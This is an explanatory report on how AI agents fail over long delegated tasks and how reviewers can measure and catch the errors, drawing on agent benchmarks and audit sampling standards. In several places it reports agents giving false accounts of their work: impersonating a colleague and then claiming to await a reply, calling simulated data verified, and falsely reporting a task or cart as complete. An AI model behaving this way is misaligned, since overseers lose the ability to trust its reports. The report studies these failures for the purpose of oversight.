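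That second finding is fragile. It did not hold for any of the ten strongest models in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. Long tasks may be harder for agents than the time people take on them suggests, which would look the same as a rising failure rate. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length. Nobody seems to have established a falling rate yet, so a company should not count on its agent becoming more reliable late in a run.

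In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding subtasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots). They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, at a point that differed between settings. A constant error rate would instead remove the same fraction of successes with each added step. However, the researchers measured length in subtasks, and each subtask can add several steps, which may explain part of the sharp drop.

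### Voting on each step

The third assumption is that nobody repairs a mistake, and whether it holds depends partly on the system's design. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run on a 20-disk puzzle that takes more than a million moves. For an even chance of finishing without an error, the formula would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move. The system instead sampled each move from the model at least three times, discarding suspicious answers and continuing until one move had enough votes. It solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

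A simpler version of voting shows why this works. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, two or more answers out of three will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. Taking the majority at every step raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 36.6% to 97%.

Voting depends on the three answers failing independently. Each move in the puzzle has a definite right answer that the model can work out from the current position. But if a supplier's bill is blurred, all three readings may contain the same wrong amount, which will then win the vote. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their addition task and found that it only marginally extended the length a model could handle. Voting also requires someone to divide the work into small steps whose answers a program can compare, which is hard for a task such as negotiating a refund.

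### How an agent reuses a wrong result

The formula covers one way long runs fail, which is that more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can do much of a long task correctly and still almost never complete it. On 106 office tasks, the best model earned 43.9% of the available credit for partial results but completed only 3.8% of the tasks, taking 175 steps on average.

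An agent can also reuse a wrong intermediate result as if it were correct. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a database query that leaves out a filter. Many databases mark records as deleted instead of removing them, so a query has to exclude them explicitly. Suppose the company with the invoice agent asks another agent to propose next year's purchasing budget. The database holds the year's 6,000 valid invoices and 300 deleted duplicates, averaging $800 each. The agent's query doesn't exclude the duplicates.

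| Step | Correct figure | Agent's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the year's invoices into a working table | 6,000 invoices | 6,300 invoices |
| 2. Add up the amounts | $4,800,000 | $5,040,000 |
| 3. Divide by 12 for a monthly average | $400,000 | $420,000 |
| 4. Add 10% for expected growth | $440,000 | $462,000 |
| 5. Multiply by 12 for next year's budget | $5,280,000 | $5,544,000 |

The proposed budget is $264,000 too high. Only step 1 contains a mistake, and the query there is valid, so it runs without an error. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic in the other four steps would find it correct. The final figure also looks plausible because it is only 5% too high. To correct it, someone has to find the missing filter and repeat every later step.

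Agents can reuse false beliefs in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

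One study used a language model to read 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, and to trace each failure to its earliest cause. In 74 of the runs, agents kept and reused something that was already wrong. Wrong decisions made with adequate information caused 42% of the failures, and invented facts or results caused another 26%.

No human checked a sample of these classifications, although the researchers compared some of them with existing human labels. In 88 of the runs, a person had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model's choice was within one step of that mark 59% of the time. When the two differed, the model usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on.

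### How a run drifts from its goal

An agent can also do each step competently and still do the wrong job. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a shopping agent that begins by filtering for new products, as instructed, and much later puts a refurbished one in the basket. The instruction is still in the text the model receives, but the model no longer follows it.

Drift differs from the missing filter because it can happen without any figure being wrong. If a manager asks for a budget that leaves out one-off purchases, and the agent stops following that instruction halfway through, its sums may all be correct. Rechecking them would not reveal the mistake, so a reviewer has to compare the budget with the original request.

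The analysis of 95 failed runs identified drift in 36 of them. Many runs showed more than one problem, so this figure overlaps with the 74 in which agents reused something wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues also found forgotten instructions in all four of their settings. They sorted failures into seven categories:

- undetected changes in the environment
- misunderstood instructions
- faulty plans
- accumulated earlier errors
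- false assumptions
- forgotten constraints
- information lost from memory

The first four categories, which arise as a run unfolds, made up 72.5% of failures. Here too, a language model sorted the failures, but its labels agreed strongly with a human's on 40 failed runs. Two human experts who independently labeled 40 runs agreed with each other somewhat less, so the boundaries between categories are probably blurred.

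### The delay between cause and symptom

The best measurements of delay come from *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that operate a computer through its screen and command line. The researchers joined short tasks into longer workflows, so that the agent had to find a value in one task to use in the next. Because they knew the correct value at every step, they could locate the first mistake an agent made and did not undo. Human annotators then verified it.

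The study covers 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the errors, 78.1% became visible three or more steps after their cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. In 60% of the runs where the error became visible, the first sign came at the final step. In one run, an agent that had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order failed to open the order history at step 3. The problem became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

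Most of these errors (57.3%) came from faulty plans or misread information rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button. Some agents chose records from the wrong year, and others misread a quantity and then ordered it. A wrong click usually shows on the next screen, but a record from the wrong year is harder to spot because it looks much like one from the right year.

These delays are probably longer than those in everyday work, because Hu and colleagues chose workflows in which early mistakes would affect later results and studied only failed runs. If an agent notices a mistake after two steps and fixes it, the run may well succeed and so be left out of the data.

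In other studies, too, the causes came early. In the multi-agent runs that had human labels, the median failure began 18% of the way through. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. Their own figure for the delay, a median of 67% of the run, is less informative because they treated the failing final answer or the end of the run as the symptom.

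An error is harder for the agent to fix when its effects appear much later. The agents in the computer-use study could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot showing the original mistake was often gone by the time its effects were obvious.

### What self-correction recovers

Agents repair some of their own mistakes. In 11 of the runs with human labels, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the main cause of the failure came later than the step a person had marked. In most of these, the marked step was a real error, but the agents later fixed it and a different error caused the failure.

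When an error persisted, however, the agents rarely used the evidence against it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but never fully removed what was wrong. This is partly a result of studying only failed runs, since a run in which agents removed the only error would probably have succeeded.

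Hu and colleagues tested recovery by returning agents to their own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent recognized a problem more than 44.0% of the time. The highest success rate was 25.5%, even though a task counted as solved if the agent completed it in any of three attempts. Recognizing the error helped only a little. On average, agents completed the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognized it and 12.2% of those in which they didn't.

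Training on 8,577 examples of recovery from real errors raised the rate at which a small model recognized its own errors from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work raised it only to 23.6%.

Agents that do not recognize their errors might still be able to fix them once told. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 129 errors that agents had made while handling customer requests, operating software and using personal apps. Each model continued the task from just after an error, usually one made by a different model. It received no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error or guidance on repairing it.

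The best model fully recovered 16% of the time without help and 27% with repair guidance. Full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving other protected data intact, finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the error. In one set of tests with known fixes, telling models that an error existed, or where it was, made almost no difference because these models mostly lacked a way to repair it. Repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs.

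The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to correct with the available tools, and they could not determine whether another 57 could be corrected. A company that relies on self-correction therefore needs to know which of its agent's actions are reversible. An agent can correct a draft payment, but it may not be able to recall money that has left the bank.

The study also found that finishing a task is poor evidence that an agent has repaired an error. In the tests with personal apps, 84 runs passed the original test of success, but 40 of those left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. An invoice agent could likewise pay the right supplier the right amount, mark the invoice as settled and leave an earlier duplicate payment untouched.

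### Why an error's first size is a poor guide

Auditors measure misstatements in money and add them up, but the amount of an error inside a run depends on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent misreads an exchange rate of $1.08 per euro as $1.18, an error of ten cents. The company overpays by $80 if the run pays one €800 bill, and by $30,000 if it pays a batch of bills worth €300,000. A reviewer who applied the $2,500 clearly trivial threshold to the ten-cent error would ignore it in both cases, even though the larger overpayment is above the threshold.

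Errors inside a run can also multiply. If the agent overstates both the number of units and the price by 10%, the bill is 21% too high. Other errors may have no effect on the result, for example if the agent misreads a delivery date and then never uses it. Counting the mistaken steps doesn't measure the size of the error either. The budget contained one mistaken step and five wrong figures, but the result was a single overstatement of $264,000.

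Auditors who find a faulty assumption also look for everything it affected, but they usually do so in accounts the company has already prepared, where each misstatement has an amount. A reviewer who watches an agent's steps may find the mistake before its effect can be measured.

An auditor's method of adding up errors still works for what a run produces, such as a payment, an entry in the accounts or a budget figure. For example, a reviewer can add up the invoice agent's $200 overpayments across 300 runs. The clearly trivial threshold should also apply to these final amounts. A reviewer who finds a mistake partway through a run shouldn't dismiss it just because it is small at that point. The reviewer has to trace which later steps used the result, and whether it went into any file or supplier record that the agent will use in later sessions.

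## Whether long delegated work fails by many small errors or a few large ones

The invoice agent overpaid $60,000 through 300 errors averaging $200. Six errors of $10,000 would have cost the company as much, but reviewers would need a different kind of check to catch them. A running total reveals frequent small errors months before they become material, while a single large error can exceed the limit on the day it happens. Several research groups have tested agents on long or repeated work with documents, accounts and software, and their results help show which pattern is more common.

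### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a paper by three Microsoft researchers (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). They built a test called DELEGATE-52 to measure how much language models damage a document over a long series of edits. They collected real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote five to ten editing tasks for each set of documents.

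Every task comes with a second instruction that undoes it. In one, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage by comparing the document before and after, without asking an expert to write the correct answer to each task.

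The main experiment chained ten round trips, each made up of an edit and its reversal, for a total of 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session with no memory of earlier ones, but the model started from the document the previous session had produced, so any damage carried over. The model also received related files it didn't need, as an office worker might.

The researchers wrote a separate program to score the results in each field. An undamaged document scores 100. The program for recipes gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

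### What happened over 20 interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents, which lost half their content on average by this measure. The table shows six models. Its last column gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
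| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

Scores on a short test did not predict scores on a long one well. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

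The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models meeting the standard. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

Scores fell further on longer documents. In a separate test across five fields, GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The gap was seven points after the first round trip. Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 points after 20.

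When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have used code to change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, but they often rewrote whole files. Using the tools also gave them more text to keep track of.

### Why the damage slowed down

The per-step formula assumes a constant error rate. If GPT-5.4 had preserved 94.3% of the remaining content in every round trip, its final score would have been

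100 × 0.943¹⁰ = 55.6.

The actual score was 71.5. The model lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip but only 0.8% of what remained in the tenth. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 finished at 58.7, while losing 5.7% in every round trip would have left it at about 5.

Repetition explains part of the slowdown in the decline. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten tasks, so models repeated some. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times and 66.9 when it rotated through different edits. New kinds of edits evidently caused most of the loss. An agent that keeps receiving unfamiliar tasks might decline faster than the models did in the 100-interaction test.

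Zhao's point about mixing easy and hard tasks applies to documents too. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip, the average score would be 94.3 after one round trip, the same as GPT-5.4's, and about 65 after ten.

A company should therefore not use a constant rate to predict an agent's long-run damage from a short trial, even though doing so overestimated the damage here. It should also not take a slowing decline as a sign that the agent has learned to handle the document.

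### How much of the damage came from large drops

A smooth decline in the average could result from every document losing a little each time, or from a few documents losing a lot. Laban and colleagues checked which it was by counting "critical" failures, defined as round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points.

| Model | Runs with at least one large drop | Points lost per run in large drops | Points lost per run in smaller drops |
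|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

A model typically returns a nearly perfect document in some rounds and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These large drops accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's damage and an even larger share of every other model's, so the researchers conclude that models do not fail through "death by a thousand cuts".

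Few documents therefore score near the average. About 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no large drop, while the other 55% lost about 48 points each in large drops alone. A manager whose agent preserves about 70% of a document on average would more likely find some files largely intact and others badly damaged than moderate damage in every file.

Better models had fewer large drops, and had them later, but they were not consistently better at avoiding small ones. Losses from small drops, shown in the last column of the table, range only from 3.0 to 7.7 points and have no clear relationship to a model's overall score, while losses from large drops range from 19.2 to 89.6 points. If this pattern continues, large failures will disappear first as AI improves, and small errors will make up a growing share of the remaining damage.

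### Whether a large drop is one large error

DELEGATE-52 measures damage by round trip, so it shows that the damage is concentrated in a few round trips but not how many errors each contains. Suppose an agent splits a ledger of 200 transactions by type of expense and loses 24 of them. If the score is proportional to the number of transactions, it falls by 12 points, which counts as one critical failure. An auditor would count 24 missing transactions, any of which might be clearly trivial on its own.

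Whether this is one error or 24 depends on the cause. If the agent skipped a whole category, the 24 omissions have a single explanation, and someone who finds one can find the others. If it lost track of individual transactions here and there, the same 12-point drop is the sum of many small errors that happened to occur together.

The result also depends on the choice of a ten-point cut-off. If the agent had lost 18 transactions instead of 24, the drop would have been nine points and counted as small. Two such drops in a row would remove 18 points without counting as a critical failure. A higher cut-off would lower the share of damage attributed to large drops, and a lower one would raise it. The cut-off probably does not explain the whole pattern, though, because runs with large drops lost far more than ten points in those drops.

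A more serious problem with disregarding the small drops is that they can be material even if they make up a minority of the damage. GPT-5.4's smaller drops added up to 6.3 points per run. Later edits sometimes restored a few points, so the net loss would be somewhat lower, but it could still easily exceed the two points that the researchers allow a "ready" model. Although similarity points are not dollars, the invoice agent's overpayments were also material despite being a small share of the company's spending.

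The scores can also understate important errors. If an agent changes one digit of a supplier's bank account number, the document stays almost identical to the original, but the next payment may go to the wrong account.

### How far the results apply to real work

In a later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's research team describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. Strong models lost roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, while Python files lost less than 1% on average. The team adds that its simple tools do not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with repeated verification, specialized software and human oversight.

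Microsoft's warning against applying the scores directly to a product is fair. Half of the interactions also consisted of undoing an earlier edit, which ordinary work seldom requires. However, Microsoft sells AI products and gives no measurements of how much damage the commercial safeguards prevent. Its point about verification also supports checking an agent's work, since the experiment tested what happens when nobody does.

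Other features of the test probably made it easier than real work. The instructions were complete and precise, and the documents were fairly short. In about one in six of the steps the researchers examined, the model made only part of the edit. A partial edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores for these steps may be too high.

The models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's models improved on this test from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months, so later models may well do better. The evidence on models from the second half of 2026 comes from different tests, most of which use separate tasks instead of long chains.

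### Closing the books

Accounting offers a more natural chain of tasks, because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. In 2025, Penrose Labs, which has a commercial interest in the subject, tested popular models on closing a real business's books month after month. The test, AccountingBench, covered one year of the business's accounts. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models failed and treats the result as evidence that they are unsuited to accurate accounting.

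The result shows that those models could not keep books reliably, but either many small errors or a few large ones could have caused the poor outcome at year end. If the cash balance is $12,000 too high in December, the agent may have overstated it by another $1,000 every month or misrecorded one $12,000 payment in June. To distinguish the two patterns, a reviewer has to measure each month's new error separately from the error brought forward, much as auditors do when they compare the rollover and iron curtain tests.

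A newer test covers models released in 2026. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote its tasks, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. Each task is set at month-end in a fictional company, and graders check the agent's work against an average of 13.7 criteria. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 9.5% of the tasks.

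Those two figures together imply that errors were concentrated in certain tasks, while others had none. If the model had an independent 56.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete a task with 14 criteria about 0.03% of the time. The actual rate was about 300 times as high. This pattern fits the uneven damage in DELEGATE-52, but it does not prove that one bad step ruined each failed task, because differences in difficulty and in the number of criteria could also produce it.

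Mercor also describes how an agent may find a discrepancy early in a task, then leave it out of the final accounting entry or contradict it. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had found the discrepancy would miss the error in the books.

### Small changes to office files

Newer agents still make small changes that nobody asked for. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three products, including OpenAI's Codex with a model labeled gpt-6-sol, on 170 separate spreadsheet, presentation and document editing tasks. No product met every requirement on any of the 50 hardest tasks.

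The easy tasks reveal more about small errors. Codex made the requested change in all 50, but in eight of the 20 spreadsheet tasks it also made a hidden worksheet visible. These errors probably share a cause, and they would recur if a company had the agent edit thousands of spreadsheets. Most would be harmless, but some might expose confidential data such as salaries.

Each of the eight spreadsheets scored 90 out of 100 because the scoring rules deduct ten points for any unrequested change of this kind. DELEGATE-52 uses a different scale, but a ten-point loss there would have made this a critical failure. An error can look large or small depending on how the scoring program weights it.

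Some errors have no effect when an agent makes them. In one of Wu and Wu's cases, the operator of another product, WorkBuddy, reported that the agent had replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The number was right that day but would stay the same when the underlying data changed. A reviewer who measured the error by its immediate effect would record it as zero.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, found similar damage to formulas and tables. GPT-5.5 working through Codex completed 67.1% of 210 document tasks, but agents' success rates fell close to zero on complex spreadsheet workflows, where many cells depend on one another. Agents often made the local edit correctly but failed to keep the rest of the file consistent with it.

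### Code that agents keep extending

Python was the safest field in DELEGATE-52, but the models there only had to change code and restore it. Real software grows as its users ask for new features. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent had to add features to the program it had written so far. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code and later has to make it handle other languages. An agent that has built Python's rules into every part of the tool must then rewrite much of it.

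The researchers measured two kinds of gradual decline. *Structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already very complex, rose in 77% of runs. *Verbosity*, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, rose in 75.5%. The agents' code deteriorated several times faster than code in 473 public projects, though a stage in the test may not involve the same amount of work as a step in a project's history. Instructions to write cleaner code reduced initial verbosity by about a third but did not slow the later decline.

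This is much closer to an accumulation of small errors. No single duplicated line matters, and a program can keep passing its tests while each new feature becomes harder to add. A reviewer who approved each stage separately could miss the trend.

The same experiment shows how failures carry forward. GPT-5.5, the best model, completed 196 stages. All the new features worked in 55 of them, but all the earlier features also worked in only 29 of those 55. In the other 26, a reviewer who tested just the new features would have approved a program in which an earlier feature was broken. The agent may have made fewer than 26 separate mistakes, because one mistake can cause test failures at every later stage until someone fixes it.

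Tests may not catch unrequested changes either. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) analyzed 530 code repairs that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. In 34.7% of them, the model had altered what the program produced or how it affected other data. The sample included only excessive repairs, so the rate among all repairs would be lower.

### Which checks suit each pattern

A company that reviews an agent's work may face both patterns. The table compares three ways the invoice agent could overpay by $60,000 in a year. In each case, a reviewer picks 384 of the 6,000 invoices, and every invoice has an equal chance of selection.

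| Overpayments in a year (invented) | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Effect on the true running total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of $200 | Nearly 100% | Rises by about $5,000 a month |
| 6 of $10,000 | 33% | Rises by $10,000 every two months |
| 1 of $60,000 | 6.4% | Jumps from zero to above the limit |

A sample and a running total work well for the 300 small errors but badly for the single large one. The sample would probably miss it, and it would exceed the $50,000 limit as soon as anyone recorded it. Monetary-unit sampling would improve the odds of finding large overpayments because it is more likely to select large payments. It would not help with a damaged contract or customer list, which has no dollar amounts to sample by.

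Catching rare large failures requires a check on every task, preferably before the result takes effect. For example, a program could hold any payment more than $5,000 above its purchase order. If the orders were right, this would stop all six $10,000 errors but none of the 300 small ones.

A program could count the entries in a ledger before and after an agent reorganizes it. That would catch deleted entries, but deletions accounted for only 22–27% of the damage by the two Claude models in DELEGATE-52. Most of the rest was content that was present but wrong, so the program should also compare amounts, dates and names. The company should also keep a copy of the file from before each task. Otherwise the agent's damaged version becomes the only record and will be used as the correct version in the next comparison.

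A company that cannot check every task equally well could start with those that reorganize a whole document. Laban and colleagues found that, in single round trips, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at splitting, merging and classifying content than at making local changes. Tasks that combined several operations also scored lower, with the average falling from 94.0 for one operation to 82.6 for five.

Checks on individual tasks cannot replace a running total. If a program had stopped every drop of ten points or more in DELEGATE-52, and the agent had otherwise behaved the same, GPT-5.4 would still have lost up to six points per document through smaller changes.

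## Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

A list of found errors is incomplete, so auditors must also estimate the errors that reviewers missed, in both the work they checked and the work they did not. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires auditors to include in their running total a best estimate of all the misstatement in the accounts they tested, "not just the amount of misstatements specifically identified".

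Suppose a reviewer checks 60 of the invoice agent's 500 invoices for one month and finds three overpayments totaling $600. The list for the month totals $600, but the 440 unchecked invoices probably contain overpayments too.

### Projecting a sample to the whole month

The reviewer checked 12% of the invoices, so the estimate for the month is

projected misstatement = $600 ÷ 0.12 = $5,000.

This figure includes the $600 already found. If the company corrects those three errors, an estimated $4,400 remains.

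The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, has a similar example, in which $3,000 of error in a sample of 50 from 1,000 items projects to $60,000. It accepts other methods too, so a reviewer could scale by value instead of by number. If the 60 invoices were worth $60,000 out of the month's $400,000, the $600 would be 1% of their value and the projection would be $4,000. Scaling by value makes more sense if larger invoices tend to have larger overpayments.

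A projection applies only to the group the sample came from. If the reviewer checks all 20 invoices above $5,000 and samples the rest, they add any error in the large invoices to the total unchanged and project only the error in the sample. The sample also has to be representative, because projecting from invoices that the reviewer picked for looking suspicious would probably overstate the error.

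Managers may want to leave out an unusually large error. If the three overpayments were $100, $100 and $4,000, the projection would be $35,000, almost all of it from one invoice. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the rest. The AUASB has the same rule. Even when auditors leave the $4,000 out of the projection, they still count the $4,000 itself if nobody corrects it. The rule is strict because small samples seldom contain large errors, so a reviewer who dismissed each one as an anomaly would never include any in an estimate.

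### What the uncertainty means for a limit

Three errors in 60 invoices is a rate of 5%, but another 60 invoices might have contained one error or six. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 14%. At $200 per error, that is between $1,000 and $14,000 for the month. More months of checking narrow the range:

| Invoices checked | Overpayments found | 95% interval for the error rate | Overpayments in a year, at $200 each |
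|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (one month) | 3 | 1.0% to 13.9% | $12,500 to $167,000 |
| 240 (four months) | 12 | 2.6% to 8.6% | $31,000 to $103,000 |
| 720 (twelve months) | 36 | 3.5% to 6.9% | $42,000 to $82,000 |

After one month, the agent's errors could total far less than the overall materiality of $50,000 or more than three times that amount. Even after a year, the range includes $50,000. The true ranges are wider than the table shows, because it assumes every overpayment is exactly $200.

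Auditors look for assurance that the error is below the limit, so uncertainty counts against accepting the work. A company can likewise act before it has proved that its agent is over the limit. With a limit of $50,000, the PCAOB considers a projected error of $10,000 reasonably safe, but a projection close to $50,000 may leave too high a risk that the true error exceeds the limit. If the projection itself exceeds the limit, the FRC says the sample gives no reasonable basis for a conclusion.

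A sample with no errors leaves uncertainty too. After *k* clean checks in a row, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *k*. For 60 clean invoices, that limit is 5%, which could mean $60,000 of overpayments a year. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applied this rule to 140 financial briefs written by an AI model. None contained an error, but the true error rate could have been as high as 2.1%. Overpayments would reach the invoice agent's performance materiality of $37,500 at an error rate of about 3.1%, so a reviewer would need 95 clean invoices in a row to rule that out with the same confidence.

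### Measuring detection with planted errors

The projection assumes that the reviewer recognized every error in the 60 invoices. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the standard, defines *non-sampling risk* as the chance that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to sampling. For example, an auditor may read a document and not notice the misstatement in it. The PCAOB says, in wording that applies until December 15, 2026, that good planning, supervision and firm management can make this risk negligible.

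A company can measure the risk by planting errors. Someone puts known errors into copies of invoices, mixes them with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is 60%, and

estimated total = projected misstatement ÷ detection rate = $5,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $8,300.

Correcting for missed errors can change the conclusion. The invoice agent actually overpays $60,000 a year. Reviewers who catch 60% of the overpayments in their samples would, on average, project $36,000, which is just below performance materiality, so the company would think the agent was within its limit.

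The detection rate is an estimate too. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the rate is 45% to 74%, which puts the month's total between $6,800 and $11,100. If they caught six of ten, the total could be between $5,700 and $19,100. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the $5,000 projection.

Planted errors also have to resemble the agent's own. Lijo planted wrong figures in briefs and had an AI model check them. The model caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company and 44–67% of the other kinds. The other company's figures were easier to spot because they appeared twice in the brief. If a company planted errors that reviewers catch 89% of the time, but the agent's real errors were of a kind they catch 44% of the time, it would estimate $5,600 in errors for the month instead of $11,400.

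### How many errors people catch

The 60% is an assumption, but people who check agents' work may do no better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise an agent that operates a web browser. Each participant ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that ran to completion, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in:

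- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

Many of the mistakes were small. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

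These failure rates include errors that people noticed but could not fix, so they are not miss rates. A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing detection. Twelve other participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the ordinary record of the agent's steps for some answers, and a new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for others. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display.

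The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, whether they used the new display or the ordinary record. The new display's small advantage came entirely from right answers, since nobody who used it rejected one. But it made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. A company therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence of a high detection rate.

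The experiment was small and participants were asked to spend about five minutes on each answer, so 54% is only a rough guide. The everyday detection rate could well be lower, because participants knew they were there to judge the answers and several said they would not check so carefully in ordinary use.

Better tools can help reviewers find many more errors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a paper about an AI agent's research and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had only the paper and the code, and found 0.25 planted errors on average. The other four could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record, and found 3.5 on average. The groups were tiny and the researchers were testing their own system, but the difference is large. A company can learn little about its own reviewers from a detection rate measured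 with different tools and records.

### How expectations change the amount of checking

Reviewers also find fewer errors if they expect few and therefore check less. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and a defective brief had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the share of errors it caught rose with effort:

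| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. Under its instructions, a lookup took three minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were defective. When told truthfully that the rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At rates of 10% and above, it checked every figure.

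In another test, 30% of the briefs were defective, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 defective briefs, which went out with a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, it caught all 12. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

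The experiment used one model and one kind of task. Given the costs in its instructions, the model's choice to skip the check at 3% was reasonable, though based on false information. The false rate made the model check less but did not worsen its judgment of what it saw, since it corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error.

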